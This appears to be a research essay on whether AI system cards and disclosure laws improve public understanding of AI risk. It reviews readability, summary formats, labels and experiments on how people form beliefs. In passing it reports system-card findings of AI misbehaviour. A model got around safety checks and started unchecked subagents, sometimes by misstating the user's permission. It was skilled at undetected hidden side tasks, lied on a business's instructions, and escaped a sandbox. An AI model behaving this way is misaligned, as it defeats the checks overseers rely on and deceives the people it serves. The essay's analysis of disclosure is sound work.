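Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has about 210 pages and roughly 60,000 words. Its card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had 319 pages. By comparison, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) gave the reports on GPT-4 and Llama 2 as examples of dense technical documents and noted that such reports could exceed 50 pages. The specialist who reviewed the Claude Fable 5 card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* admitted to skipping parts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that after reviewing so many cards, it made sense to focus on what was new. Newcomers can't do this because they have no earlier card to compare.

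Most lay readers would presumably try the four-page executive summary first. A common way to estimate how hard a text is to read is the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which gives the American school grade a reader should have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

In the September card's summary, the paragraph on safeguards has 112 words in six sentences, with about 1.8 syllables per word. It reads at grade 13, the first year of college. The first paragraph on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, has 147 words in five sentences, with about 1.9 syllables per word. It reads at grade 18, the second year of graduate school. Graber observed that most American adults are uncomfortable reading above grade 6.

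The formula is crude because it measures only the length of words and sentences. It rates "sandbagging" as easier than "university", although in a system card "sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test. A text can therefore score well and still confuse readers who don't know the jargon.

### What a reader must already know

One result in the alignment paragraph shows the problem. Anthropic monitored its own internal use of the model and caught it working around safety checks, or starting helpers with their checks switched off. This happened in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know several things:

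- A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one job.
- The figure describes use inside Anthropic, and the public may use the model differently.
- It counts only the cases that the monitoring caught.
- The checks included safety classifiers, which are programs that look for dangerous content, and permission hooks, which stop an agent from acting without approval.
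- The helpers were subagents, further copies of a model that an agent starts in order to share the work.
- A rate of 0.01 percent is 1 in 10,000, so 10 million completions could include almost 1,000 cases.

The meaning of "completion" makes the most difference. Suppose the true rate is just under 1 in 10,000 completions, a typical job takes 200 completions, and cases occur independently. The share of jobs with at least one case is then 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent (1 in 50). The real share is probably lower because cases may cluster in the same jobs, but a reader who takes a completion to be a whole task will still badly underestimate it.

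The next paragraph of the summary is also relevant to this figure. Anthropic found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. A low rate of detected cases is less reassuring if monitoring misses more of them, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The summary gives no number for either rating and refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has more than 60 pages on misalignment, under headings such as "Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low".

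Other parts of the summary are much easier. Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", meaning a chemical or biological one. Any newspaper reader can understand that, and it answers the first of the five quiz questions. Three weeks later, in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic explained more of its terms in passing, including what its test of covert influence campaigns scores. Companies could therefore remove some of the difficulty by editing, without leaving anything out.

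### Shorter documents

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a much shorter document would help. The document was a card summarizing an impact assessment, which is a report on the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI. In three focus groups, 12 people discussed what the card should contain and sketched their own versions. They wanted plain language, risks alongside benefits, and a way to report problems. The resulting card describes a system's purpose, benefits and risks, the precautions against those risks, the data the system uses, and its accuracy. People can scan a code on the card to open the full report.

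The researchers then recruited 235 people online: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people who matched the American population by age, sex and race. Everyone read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They got the card for one system and a longer report with the same content for the other.

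After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. The ordinary people wrote to whoever had installed it, either to thank them or to ask them to remove it. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. A good email made a clear recommendation and supported it with varied arguments specific to the system.

| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
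|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Ordinary people | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Ordinary people who used the card wrote better emails than AI developers who used the full report. The comparison is slightly unfair because the developers had to give technical reasons, but it suggests that format can matter more than expertise. One participant wrote that reading the report "felt like I needed higher education". Seventy percent of the ordinary people preferred the card.

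The card also helped the experts a little more, raising developers' scores by 1.36 points and ordinary people's by 1.01. That difference may be due to chance, but it is what the knowledge gap hypothesis predicts.

Bogucka and colleagues asked no factual questions and did not test whether participants remembered the information later. Participants wrote their emails straight after reading, so the results show that the card made information easier to find and use, which is only part of understanding it. An email could get full marks whether it supported or opposed the system, so the scores don't measure whether anyone's view of the risk was accurate.

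The scoring may have favoured the card too. The best emails covered risks, data, benefits and precautions, which are roughly the card's own headings, so a participant could score well by writing a sentence about each. Even so, ordinary people averaged less than 3 out of 5. An early version of the card had a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 11, which is still hard for many adults to read.

Shorter documents can also reduce trust. Bogucka and colleagues describe an experiment by Bracamonte and others in which people without technical training saw either a long or a short model card. People found the long version harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A company that wants to reassure its customers may therefore prefer a long document, even if fewer of them can understand it.

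### Fewer facts, or better explanations

Even a short text can contain too many facts. In *Translating policy transparency into policy understanding and policy support*, Porumbescu, Bellé and colleagues (2017) varied a text's detail and layout while keeping its length about the same. A nationally representative sample of Americans read about a school district's plan to offer more science and technology teaching to disadvantaged children. Some versions gave exact figures and others used words such as "some" and "a few", and each was laid out as either a single block or bullet points. Everyone then answered nine multiple-choice questions.

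People who saw the figures got 5.3 questions right on average, and people who saw the vaguer wording got 5.51, a difference that could easily be chance. *The Link Between Transparency, Understanding, and Policy Support* (Porumbescu, Bellé and Cucciniello, 2018) reports that the effect of detail depended on layout. In a block of text, detail made no significant difference. With bullet points, the vaguer version produced the best scores of all and the detailed version the worst. The abstract of the 2017 article makes the stronger claim that detailed information reduces understanding, but on the averages, that seems to hold only for bullet points.

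This finding suggests that the usual way of making documents friendlier, breaking them into short points and keeping all the numbers, works poorly. The executive summary of a system card closely resembles the combination that did worst, because it consists of labelled chunks full of numbers and model names.

But taking out the figures also takes out information that readers may need. A reader told that "some" prompt injection attacks got past Claude Opus 4 knows less than one told that about one in nine did. The vaguer wording worked in the experiment because readers could answer the questions without the numbers, whereas understanding an AI risk often depends on knowing the number.

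The researchers also asked people how well they thought they understood the plan. The figures made people feel they understood less, although their scores were about the same. People who scored higher were less willing to give part of their income to such a policy, and the strongest supporters were those who felt they understood it best but understood it least. The researchers did not experimentally vary how well people understood the plan, so this does not show that understanding reduced support. Still, an easy-to-read summary could leave people confident in a company's precautions even if they cannot name any of them.

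Explaining the jargon looks more promising than removing detail. In an experiment on financial reports for citizens, Langella found that explaining technical terms improved understanding. Charts and other graphics helped about as much, but using both brought no further benefit. In a later experiment by Porumbescu, Cucciniello and two colleagues, reported in Bocconi University's *When Policy Transparency Pays*, transparency did improve people's understanding of a policy. These results suggest that ordinary people can learn from official documents, and that small choices about wording and layout affect how much they learn.

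### Labels

The shortest disclosure is a label, like the energy rating on a fridge. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels help people avoid bad AI systems. They used the economic idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones before paying.

Researchers paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each: whether a skin blemish was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each one, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones, called lemons, only 15 percent. The researchers assumed people working alone would be right about 55 percent of the time.

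Participants faced a pool of systems that included three, six or nine lemons. Some saw no information about the systems. Others got partial disclosure, a label showing each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, just as a real product can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. Another group, which faced nine lemons, got full disclosure, the same label plus a rating of each system's training data, which identified every lemon. That group had 30 people, and the other six had 50 each.

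Bayes' rule gives the best that anyone could do with the accuracy label alone. If λ is the share of lemons in the pool, the chance that a system with a high score is a lemon is:

(λ × ⅓) / (λ × ⅓ + 1 − λ)

With six lemons, for example, two of the six systems with high scores are lemons, so someone who reads the labels carefully would still pick a lemon a third of the time. The table compares this benchmark with people's choices when they used an AI system.

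| Lemons in the pool | Lemons chosen, no label | Lemons chosen, accuracy label | Best possible with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

People used the label well. With three lemons, they did better than the benchmark, perhaps because something else on the screen helped them spot the bad system. With the label, people made about 1.2 more correct decisions out of every ten when there were three lemons, and about 0.8 more when there were six. There was no clear gain with nine lemons.

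Erlei and colleagues say people chose lemons from the worst pool 55 percentage points too often. They seem to be comparing people's choices with the 30 percent of all ten systems that were high-scoring lemons. But someone who picks at random from only the high-scoring systems will get a lemon 75 percent of the time, so the excess was closer to 10 points.

Using the AI systems at all was the bigger mistake in that pool. Even someone who read the labels perfectly would have got a right answer from the systems about 34 percent of the time, compared with the 55 percent expected from working alone. People in the two groups without full disclosure still handed about a third of their decisions to the systems. The label helped them choose between systems but did not make them better at deciding whether to use one.

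The group with full disclosure made the opposite mistake, handing over just 57.7 percent of their decisions to AI even though they could identify the one good system every time. When they did use an AI system, they chose a lemon in only 7.7 percent of cases. People can evidently understand a disclosure and still not act on it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but did not test these explanations.

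These participants had advantages that readers of real disclosures lack. A tutorial explained the labels, and only people who answered every question about it correctly could take part, which excluded anyone who had failed to understand. The labels were also honest, and participants learned after each of thirty decisions whether it had been right. In contrast, no label shows whether a model will help a stranger make a weapon, and readers can't find out through repeated trials.

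### Layered summaries

A developer can publish the full card for specialists and put simpler summaries on top, so that readers can stop at whatever level suits them. The reason to do this is that, as *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* puts it, no single form of documentation can serve every group equally well. Bogucka and colleagues likewise see their card as something to accompany the full report, not replace it.

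Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, rewrote part of a model card to show what a simpler layer might look like. Their version explains that a model learned from data "downloaded from the internet" and that no human monitored the process. They accept that researchers would need more, but argue that it gives policymakers enough to ask follow-up questions. Meta also has 22 system cards on Facebook and Instagram features that are meant to be readable for general users, according to Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*. They also note that companies use different structures and formats, so learning to read one company's card is of limited help in reading another's.

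The same approach could work on the alignment result described above. A plain version might read: "We checked how the model behaved when our own staff used it. In rare cases, it got around a safety check. Sometimes it did this by claiming the user had allowed more than they had. We saw such cases in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the replies we checked. Each time, the model was trying to finish its task."

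That version reads at about a grade 4 level. It also replaces the percentage with a frequency, which research cited by Bogucka and colleagues suggests is easier for people who struggle with numbers. But it leaves out the subagents, and a reader could still mistake a reply for a whole task. Another sentence or two would fix both problems, but after a dozen such fixes the text would no longer be short.

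Frontier developers already publish summaries, with mixed results. OpenAI put a numbered list of main points in GPT-6 Astra's card and published a similar list separately. The list is short, but some of its language is technical. One point was that the model's "monitorability" had decreased. This shows that a company's summary can include bad news, but few readers will know that the word refers to how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour. In another point, OpenAI said it had added "misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference".

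Companies also decide what goes in the top layer, which often doubles as an advertisement. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its announcement covered alignment in one paragraph, which explained that misaligned behaviour includes deception and reported that the level was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. It referred readers to the card for the rest. Readers who had never heard of Opus 4.8 would have learned little more than that the level was low. A regulator or an independent group could write the summaries instead, though this would cause some delay.

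### Asking a chatbot

Readers can now also ask a chatbot to explain a card. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* recommends this to anyone who gets confused, and suggests Fable, Opus or Sol, models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A chatbot can define "completion", work out what 0.01 percent means for a whole job, and rephrase its explanation in simpler words. Langella's result gives some reason for optimism, since explaining jargon is what chatbots do most easily. One participant in the study by Bogucka and colleagues complained that the card had filled-in boxes but didn't explain what they meant, which a chatbot could have done.

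Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 give reasons both to trust such answers and to check them. The model was less likely than its predecessors to invent the contents of material it had been given, which is encouraging for readers who upload the card. But when answering factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its knowledge also stops in June 2026, before the card came out in September. A reader who asks about the card without supplying the text or letting the model search the web may get a fluent guess.

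Anthropic also found that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent models. When it rated the harm as low, it was more likely than they were to lie on the instructions of the business running a chatbot. A shop or bank running such a chatbot might prefer its customers not to worry about AI risk, so the same weakness could affect answers about a card, although Anthropic's summary does not mention testing that.

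A good explanation may also increase confidence more than knowledge, as happened with some readers in the school experiment. Researchers could check this by giving some people a card's summary, others a plain version, and others the summary with a chatbot, then asking everyone the five quiz questions a week later. The test should include people with no particular interest in AI, because a chatbot mostly answers what it is asked. Someone who asks whether a model is safe may get a reassuring paragraph, while someone who already knows that monitoring can miss things will ask how many cases it missed.

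## Whether disclosure makes beliefs about AI risk more accurate

A reader can fully understand a system card and still be too worried or not worried enough about AI risk. The argument for disclosure therefore needs separate evidence for its fourth premise, that understanding makes beliefs more accurate. Most of the relevant experiments tested whether reading something changes people's beliefs, which is easier to find out than whether the new beliefs are more accurate.

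### What a missing warning means

Suppose a reader correctly believes that 10 percent of new AI models are dangerous. Honest developers test every model and put a warning in its card when the results are alarming. Because the tests are imperfect, half of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones get a warning.

Out of 2,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 1,800 are safe. The developers flag 100 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones. That leaves 1,810 cards without a flag, and 100 of those describe dangerous models:

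chance that an unflagged model is dangerous = 100 / 1,810 ≈ 5.5%

Now suppose developers leave out half of all flags, as their commercial interests might tempt them to do. Only 50 dangerous models and 45 safe ones still carry a flag, so the other 1,905 include 150 dangerous ones:

chance that an unflagged model is dangerous = 150 / 1,905 ≈ 7.9%

A reader who doesn't allow for omission will still put the danger from an unflagged model at 5.5 percent, which is about 30 percent too low. Her estimate is slightly less accurate than that of someone who never read the cards and stuck to 10 percent.

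She still gains overall, because a flagged model has a 53 percent chance of being dangerous whether or not developers drop half of the flags at random. The table shows each kind of reader's score across all 2,000 models, using the squared penalty described earlier, where lower is better.

| Reader | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Ignores the cards and says 10% for every model | 0.0900 |
| Trusts cards that omit half of the flags | 0.0815 |
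| Reads the same cards but allows for omission | 0.0809 |
| Reads honest cards | 0.0709 |

Scepticism does little to make a reader's beliefs more accurate. It corrects her estimate for unflagged models as a group, but she still can't tell which ones should have been flagged. Most of the error comes from the missing information, so a law requiring developers to report more would improve accuracy far more than a campaign telling readers to be suspicious.

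But developers might not omit flags at random. If they omitted half of the flags on dangerous models and kept all the false alarms, a model with a flag would have only a 36 percent chance of being dangerous, and a model without one would have an 8.1 percent chance. A reader who trusted the disclosures would overestimate the first risk and underestimate the second.

Honest cards can also cause excess alarm. Nearly half of the flagged models are safe, so anyone who takes a flag as proof of danger will often be wrong. People who get AI news only from headlines may hear about the 190 flagged models and none of the others. If they assume those models are typical, they will conclude that about half of all new models are dangerous, five times the true share.

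### Whether readers allow for omission

In theory, readers can force companies to be candid by treating silence as the worst possible news. Any company with something better to report then has a reason to report it, and only the worst companies stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player chose whether to disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were "insufficiently skeptical" about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback, which readers of system cards rarely get.

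Warnings on some items can also make other items seem more credible than they are. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false news headlines but not to others. In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, the warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but made the false headlines without warnings more believable. Inferring that a headline is accurate because it has no warning is reasonable if fact-checkers have looked at every headline, but not if they have looked at only a few.

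The same thing could happen with AI companies. If one developer tests its model thoroughly and reports the problems it finds in its model card, readers may assume that a rival's model is safer because its card lists fewer problems, when the rival ran fewer tests. Neither experiment involved AI, but both suggest that false reassurance is a realistic worry.

### Warnings and wording

Some critics think the language used to describe AI leads people to misjudge it. Phrases such as "the model thinks" might make readers overestimate what a system can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans with no background in computing. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

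Four groups of 200 people read neutral explanations of either the models behind chatbots or recommendation systems, written in humanlike or plainer language. The humanlike version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 100 read warnings: part of a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on blackmail experiments.

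The researchers dropped anybody who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people, including 97 who had read the warnings. This removed most of the people who had not understood what they read, so the results bear on the fourth premise rather than the third.

Hou and colleagues found that humanlike language made little or no difference to the 13 outcomes they measured. They compared the two styles with Bayes factors, which express how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When the data for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" in a system card probably won't change many readers' minds, although the study can't rule out small effects that build up over years of reading.

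The warnings had a clearer effect. Readers' rating of AI's overall effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale where lower is more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if readers' views had changed than if they had stayed the same.

The questions on safety testing are the most relevant to disclosure because much of a system card consists of test results. Participants rated how far testing can prevent various problems, from "not at all" to "to a very large extent". Among people who read the warnings, the average rating fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

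That drop is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the questions. Before the reading, they asked whether testing could eliminate flaws, stop hacking and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they asked about harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. People may rate testing differently for these problems regardless of the reading.

The other four groups answered the same two sets of questions, so they serve as a comparison. Their ratings rose by between 0.13 and 0.27 points, or about 0.18 on average. Among people who read the warnings, confidence in testing fell by 0.32 points, which is a drop of about half a point relative to the other groups.

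The warnings seem to have kept concern about loss of control higher than it would otherwise have been. Among people who read them, agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points, and Hou and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive. Agreement fell further in the other groups, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. The falls may reflect the second set of statements, which was more extreme and included the claim that humans may become unable to turn AI systems off.

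The experiment shows that a short reading can change what people believe about safety tests. This is necessary for the fourth premise but doesn't establish it, because a packet made up entirely of warnings would probably reduce confidence in testing even if testing worked well. People who lost confidence may still have become better informed, since Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview missed the model's most worrying behaviour, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the middle of a test.

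### Whether catastrophe crowds out everyday harm

The American state laws require companies to write about mass casualties and loss of control, so disclosures might draw attention away from the harms that AI already causes. Many critics of talk about extinction fear this kind of distraction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

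*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with a few lines of text on one of three topics: AI destroying humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content rather than style.

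Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People who saw them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

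One result suggested that reading about catastrophe might distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, those who read about catastrophe rated it a negligible 0.11 points higher instead. In every group of that experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

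This is good evidence against a large and immediate distraction among readers, but it doesn't settle whether newspapers or legislatures get distracted. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story inside. The ratings also don't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

### People who know little change most

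Disclosure can also change how much people trust the organisation that publishes it. In an experiment in *Transparency and Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2016), 570 people each saw one of three versions of a realistic government website. The first had only general information, the second had information that was outdated and hard to understand, and the third had timely, clear information. Participants then judged the organisation's competence, benevolence and honesty.

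People who said they already knew a lot about government did not change their judgements. Among people who said they knew little, the unclear website lowered opinions of the organisation's competence. The clear website improved this group's opinions of the organisation's benevolence, but only among those who also tended to distrust government. That effect did not appear in the sample as a whole, and neither website changed judgements of honesty.

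The websites gave relatively positive information, so any gain in trust could have been misplaced. People with little knowledge also seem to have judged an organisation's competence partly by how well its website was written. They could similarly underrate a developer that has excellent safety tests but an unreadable model card, which gives companies some reason to write clearly.

A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 also had its largest effect on newcomers. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed his argument with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

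The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, and the average from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

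Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take the rise in both estimates and confidence as a sign that people had really changed their minds. They may be right, but a good speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

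Both studies raise a slight worry about disclosure, because the people whose views change most are those who know least, or think they know least. These people are probably also the least able to notice when a card leaves something out.

### Whether more worry means better understanding

After the Harvard event, the typical attendee was much more pessimistic than the AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent and their average was 16.2 percent. The event made attendees' beliefs less accurate if the researchers were right, but more accurate if Soares is right and the researchers underestimated the risk.

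*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for the view that informed people worry more. The answers of the 111 AI experts it surveyed fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

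Field suggests that better communication should start with AI safety concepts. But people who find AI risk implausible have little reason to study its vocabulary, so their unfamiliarity with it may be a result of their doubt rather than the cause. The most concerned experts were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance. Only about one in ten people who received the survey answered it, and most of the few safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme.

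More recent forecasts suggest that the answer depends on the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and 35 percent among the public. Greater public concern about this kind of event, which resembles the catastrophes that the state laws cover, would bring the public closer to expert opinion.

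The experts were far less pessimistic about a global catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate of the chance of one by 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Harvard answers, because disempowerment need not kill anybody. Still, an attendee who left thinking that extinction had a 70 percent chance would probably have to lower that estimate to agree with the experts.

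Agreement with experts is also a doubtful standard of accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about future threats. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes how they did on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. They badly underestimated AI progress. The experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI did reach that level by then, so a member of the public who had adopted their views would also have been wrong.

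Participants who had forecast the 38 questions well were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who had forecast them badly, so their accuracy also could not be used to decide whom to believe about extinction.

### Scoring beliefs against known answers

Researchers can avoid this dispute by testing beliefs on matters where the answer is known. They could randomly assign people to read the summary of a system card, a news article about it, or something unrelated. A week later, everybody would say how likely they thought it was that each of a series of alarming statements was true. Some possible statements are:

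- With safeguards on, more than 5 percent of the hidden-instruction attacks in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 succeeded. (True: about 11 percent did.)
- Claude Mythos Preview was easier to misuse in tests than the model before it. (False: the success rate fell by more than half.)
- Mythos gained access to its own weights when it escaped from its sandbox. (False.)
- OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing at least twice as often as it had told the public. (True, if its figures of 27 and more than 80 count the same kind of event.)

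The mixture matters because neither general suspicion nor general trust should earn a good score. Suppose four of ten such statements are true. Ruth, the worrier in the earlier example, gives each statement a 90 percent chance of being true, and Daniel gives each 10 percent. The table compares them with someone who knows how many statements are true but not which ones, and with someone who has learned from the card.

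| Person | Average belief minus true share | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 90% for every statement | +50 points | 0.49 |
| Daniel: 10% for every statement | −30 points | 0.33 |
| Knows only the true share: 40% for every statement | 0 points | 0.24 |
| Learned from the card: 80% for true statements, 20% for false ones | +4 points | 0.04 |

The middle column shows whether people are too alarmed or too reassured, and the penalty shows how accurate they are. If a card lowered Ruth's concern and raised Daniel's, average concern might not change, even though both had become better informed. A survey that measured only concern would miss this improvement.

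Whoever picks the statements could rig the result by choosing mostly frightening truths or mostly comforting ones. As a safeguard, two teams with opposing views on AI risk could each choose half of the statements, or the statements could be drawn at random from a large collection of test results and incidents.

Researchers could use the same method to measure false reassurance directly. They would show one group what a company had published about its failures, show another group nothing, and ask both about failures that a lawsuit or outside investigation later revealed. If the group that read the disclosure was more reassured and less accurate than the other group, the disclosure would have misled them, as in the example of the missing flags.

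Forecasts of events in the coming months could supplement these questions. The public has plenty of room to improve, since a sample of educated members of the public performed about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile in the 2022 tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A test full of such questions would favor people who always expect nothing to happen, so researchers would need to include events that happen fairly often, such as a company reporting that its newest model had deceived its testers.

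A good score would show that disclosure had improved beliefs about what AI models have done, how well companies' safeguards have worked and how much those companies leave out of their disclosures. People with good scores could still be wrong about extinction, because in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to beliefs about extinction.

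## What earlier disclosure laws taught the public

It will be years before a test like that can show what the AI laws have achieved, but researchers have already studied many older disclosure laws. In 1906 Congress required food makers to label ingredients accurately, and in the 1930s it required companies that sell shares to the public to reveal their finances. Researchers disagree about whether such laws work.

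Disagreement about whether disclosure laws work is partly about what counts as working. A law might increase what people know, change what they do, such as where they eat or how they vote, or change how the companies and officials who must disclose behave, even without any public response. Most studies measured behaviour, because sales, votes and emissions leave records and knowledge usually doesn't. A law can therefore appear successful in those studies without having taught the public anything.

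### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred statutes requiring disclosures in three states, two of which, California and Illinois, now also have AI disclosure laws. They argue that failure is inherent in the method, which works only if lawmakers ask for the right facts, companies present them properly, and people read, understand and use them. Each step is hard, so they rarely all succeed.

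Some of their evidence suggests that few people read disclosures. The website PC Pitstop put a clause in a software licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded to it. Somebody did so only after four months and 3,000 downloads. In a study of online contracts, about one person in 1,000 looked through the terms before agreeing, for a median of 29 seconds. A person can read fewer than 150 words in that time, about 7 percent of the text, since the terms averaged more than 2,000 words.

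Even people who get a lot of help understanding a disclosure may not learn enough from it. In one study, researchers mailed patients an explanation of how health insurers paid their doctors, then phoned to quiz them and repeat the main points. The patients' knowledge rose a great deal, but most still answered no more than half the questions correctly.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider count that disclosure as a failure because they judge disclosures by whether they equip people to make good decisions. It was a success by a less demanding standard, since the patients knew more than before. It also took far more effort than any government is likely to put into an AI system card.

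Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concluded that disclosure "cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". For example, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients, and a study found that these report cards made surgeons and hospitals reluctant to treat the sickest patients, who were likely to raise those rates. An AI developer could similarly protect its record by dropping the tests its models tend to fail.

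Several scholars think this verdict goes too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* reports one scholar's objection that the two professors ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015) accepts much of their evidence but argues that it supports testing each disclosure separately rather than abandoning them all.

Bubb also describes disclosures that changed behaviour without informing people. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6 percent. Surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the items' calorie content, but more customers mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. The signs seem to have reminded people to care about something they already partly knew.

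Cigarette warnings show that a disclosure can change behavior as intended while making beliefs less accurate. About 50 of every 100 smokers die of a smoking-related illness. Bubb calculated from survey data that 41.5 percent of smokers underestimated this number, while the rest were right or guessed too high. Gruesome pictures on packets tend to raise everyone's estimate, so they would correct the first group and mislead the second. One study estimated that such pictures reduced smoking in Canada by 12 to 20 percent, but that reduction is not evidence that smokers understood the risk better.

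### The case for simple disclosure at the right moment

Fung, Graham and Weil, the leading defenders of disclosure, studied eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found them "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". They also found some that worked, and tried to explain the difference.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how disclosure laws work as a cycle. A law makes a company release new information. People notice it and act differently, perhaps by buying something else. The company notices the change and responds by improving its product. The cycle can break at any point, and it usually breaks when the information doesn't fit into people's habits. People need the information in a simple form when and where they make a decision, and they need a real alternative to choose.

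Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems:

| Rating | Systems |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | Company finances; restaurant hygiene grades; mortgage lending |
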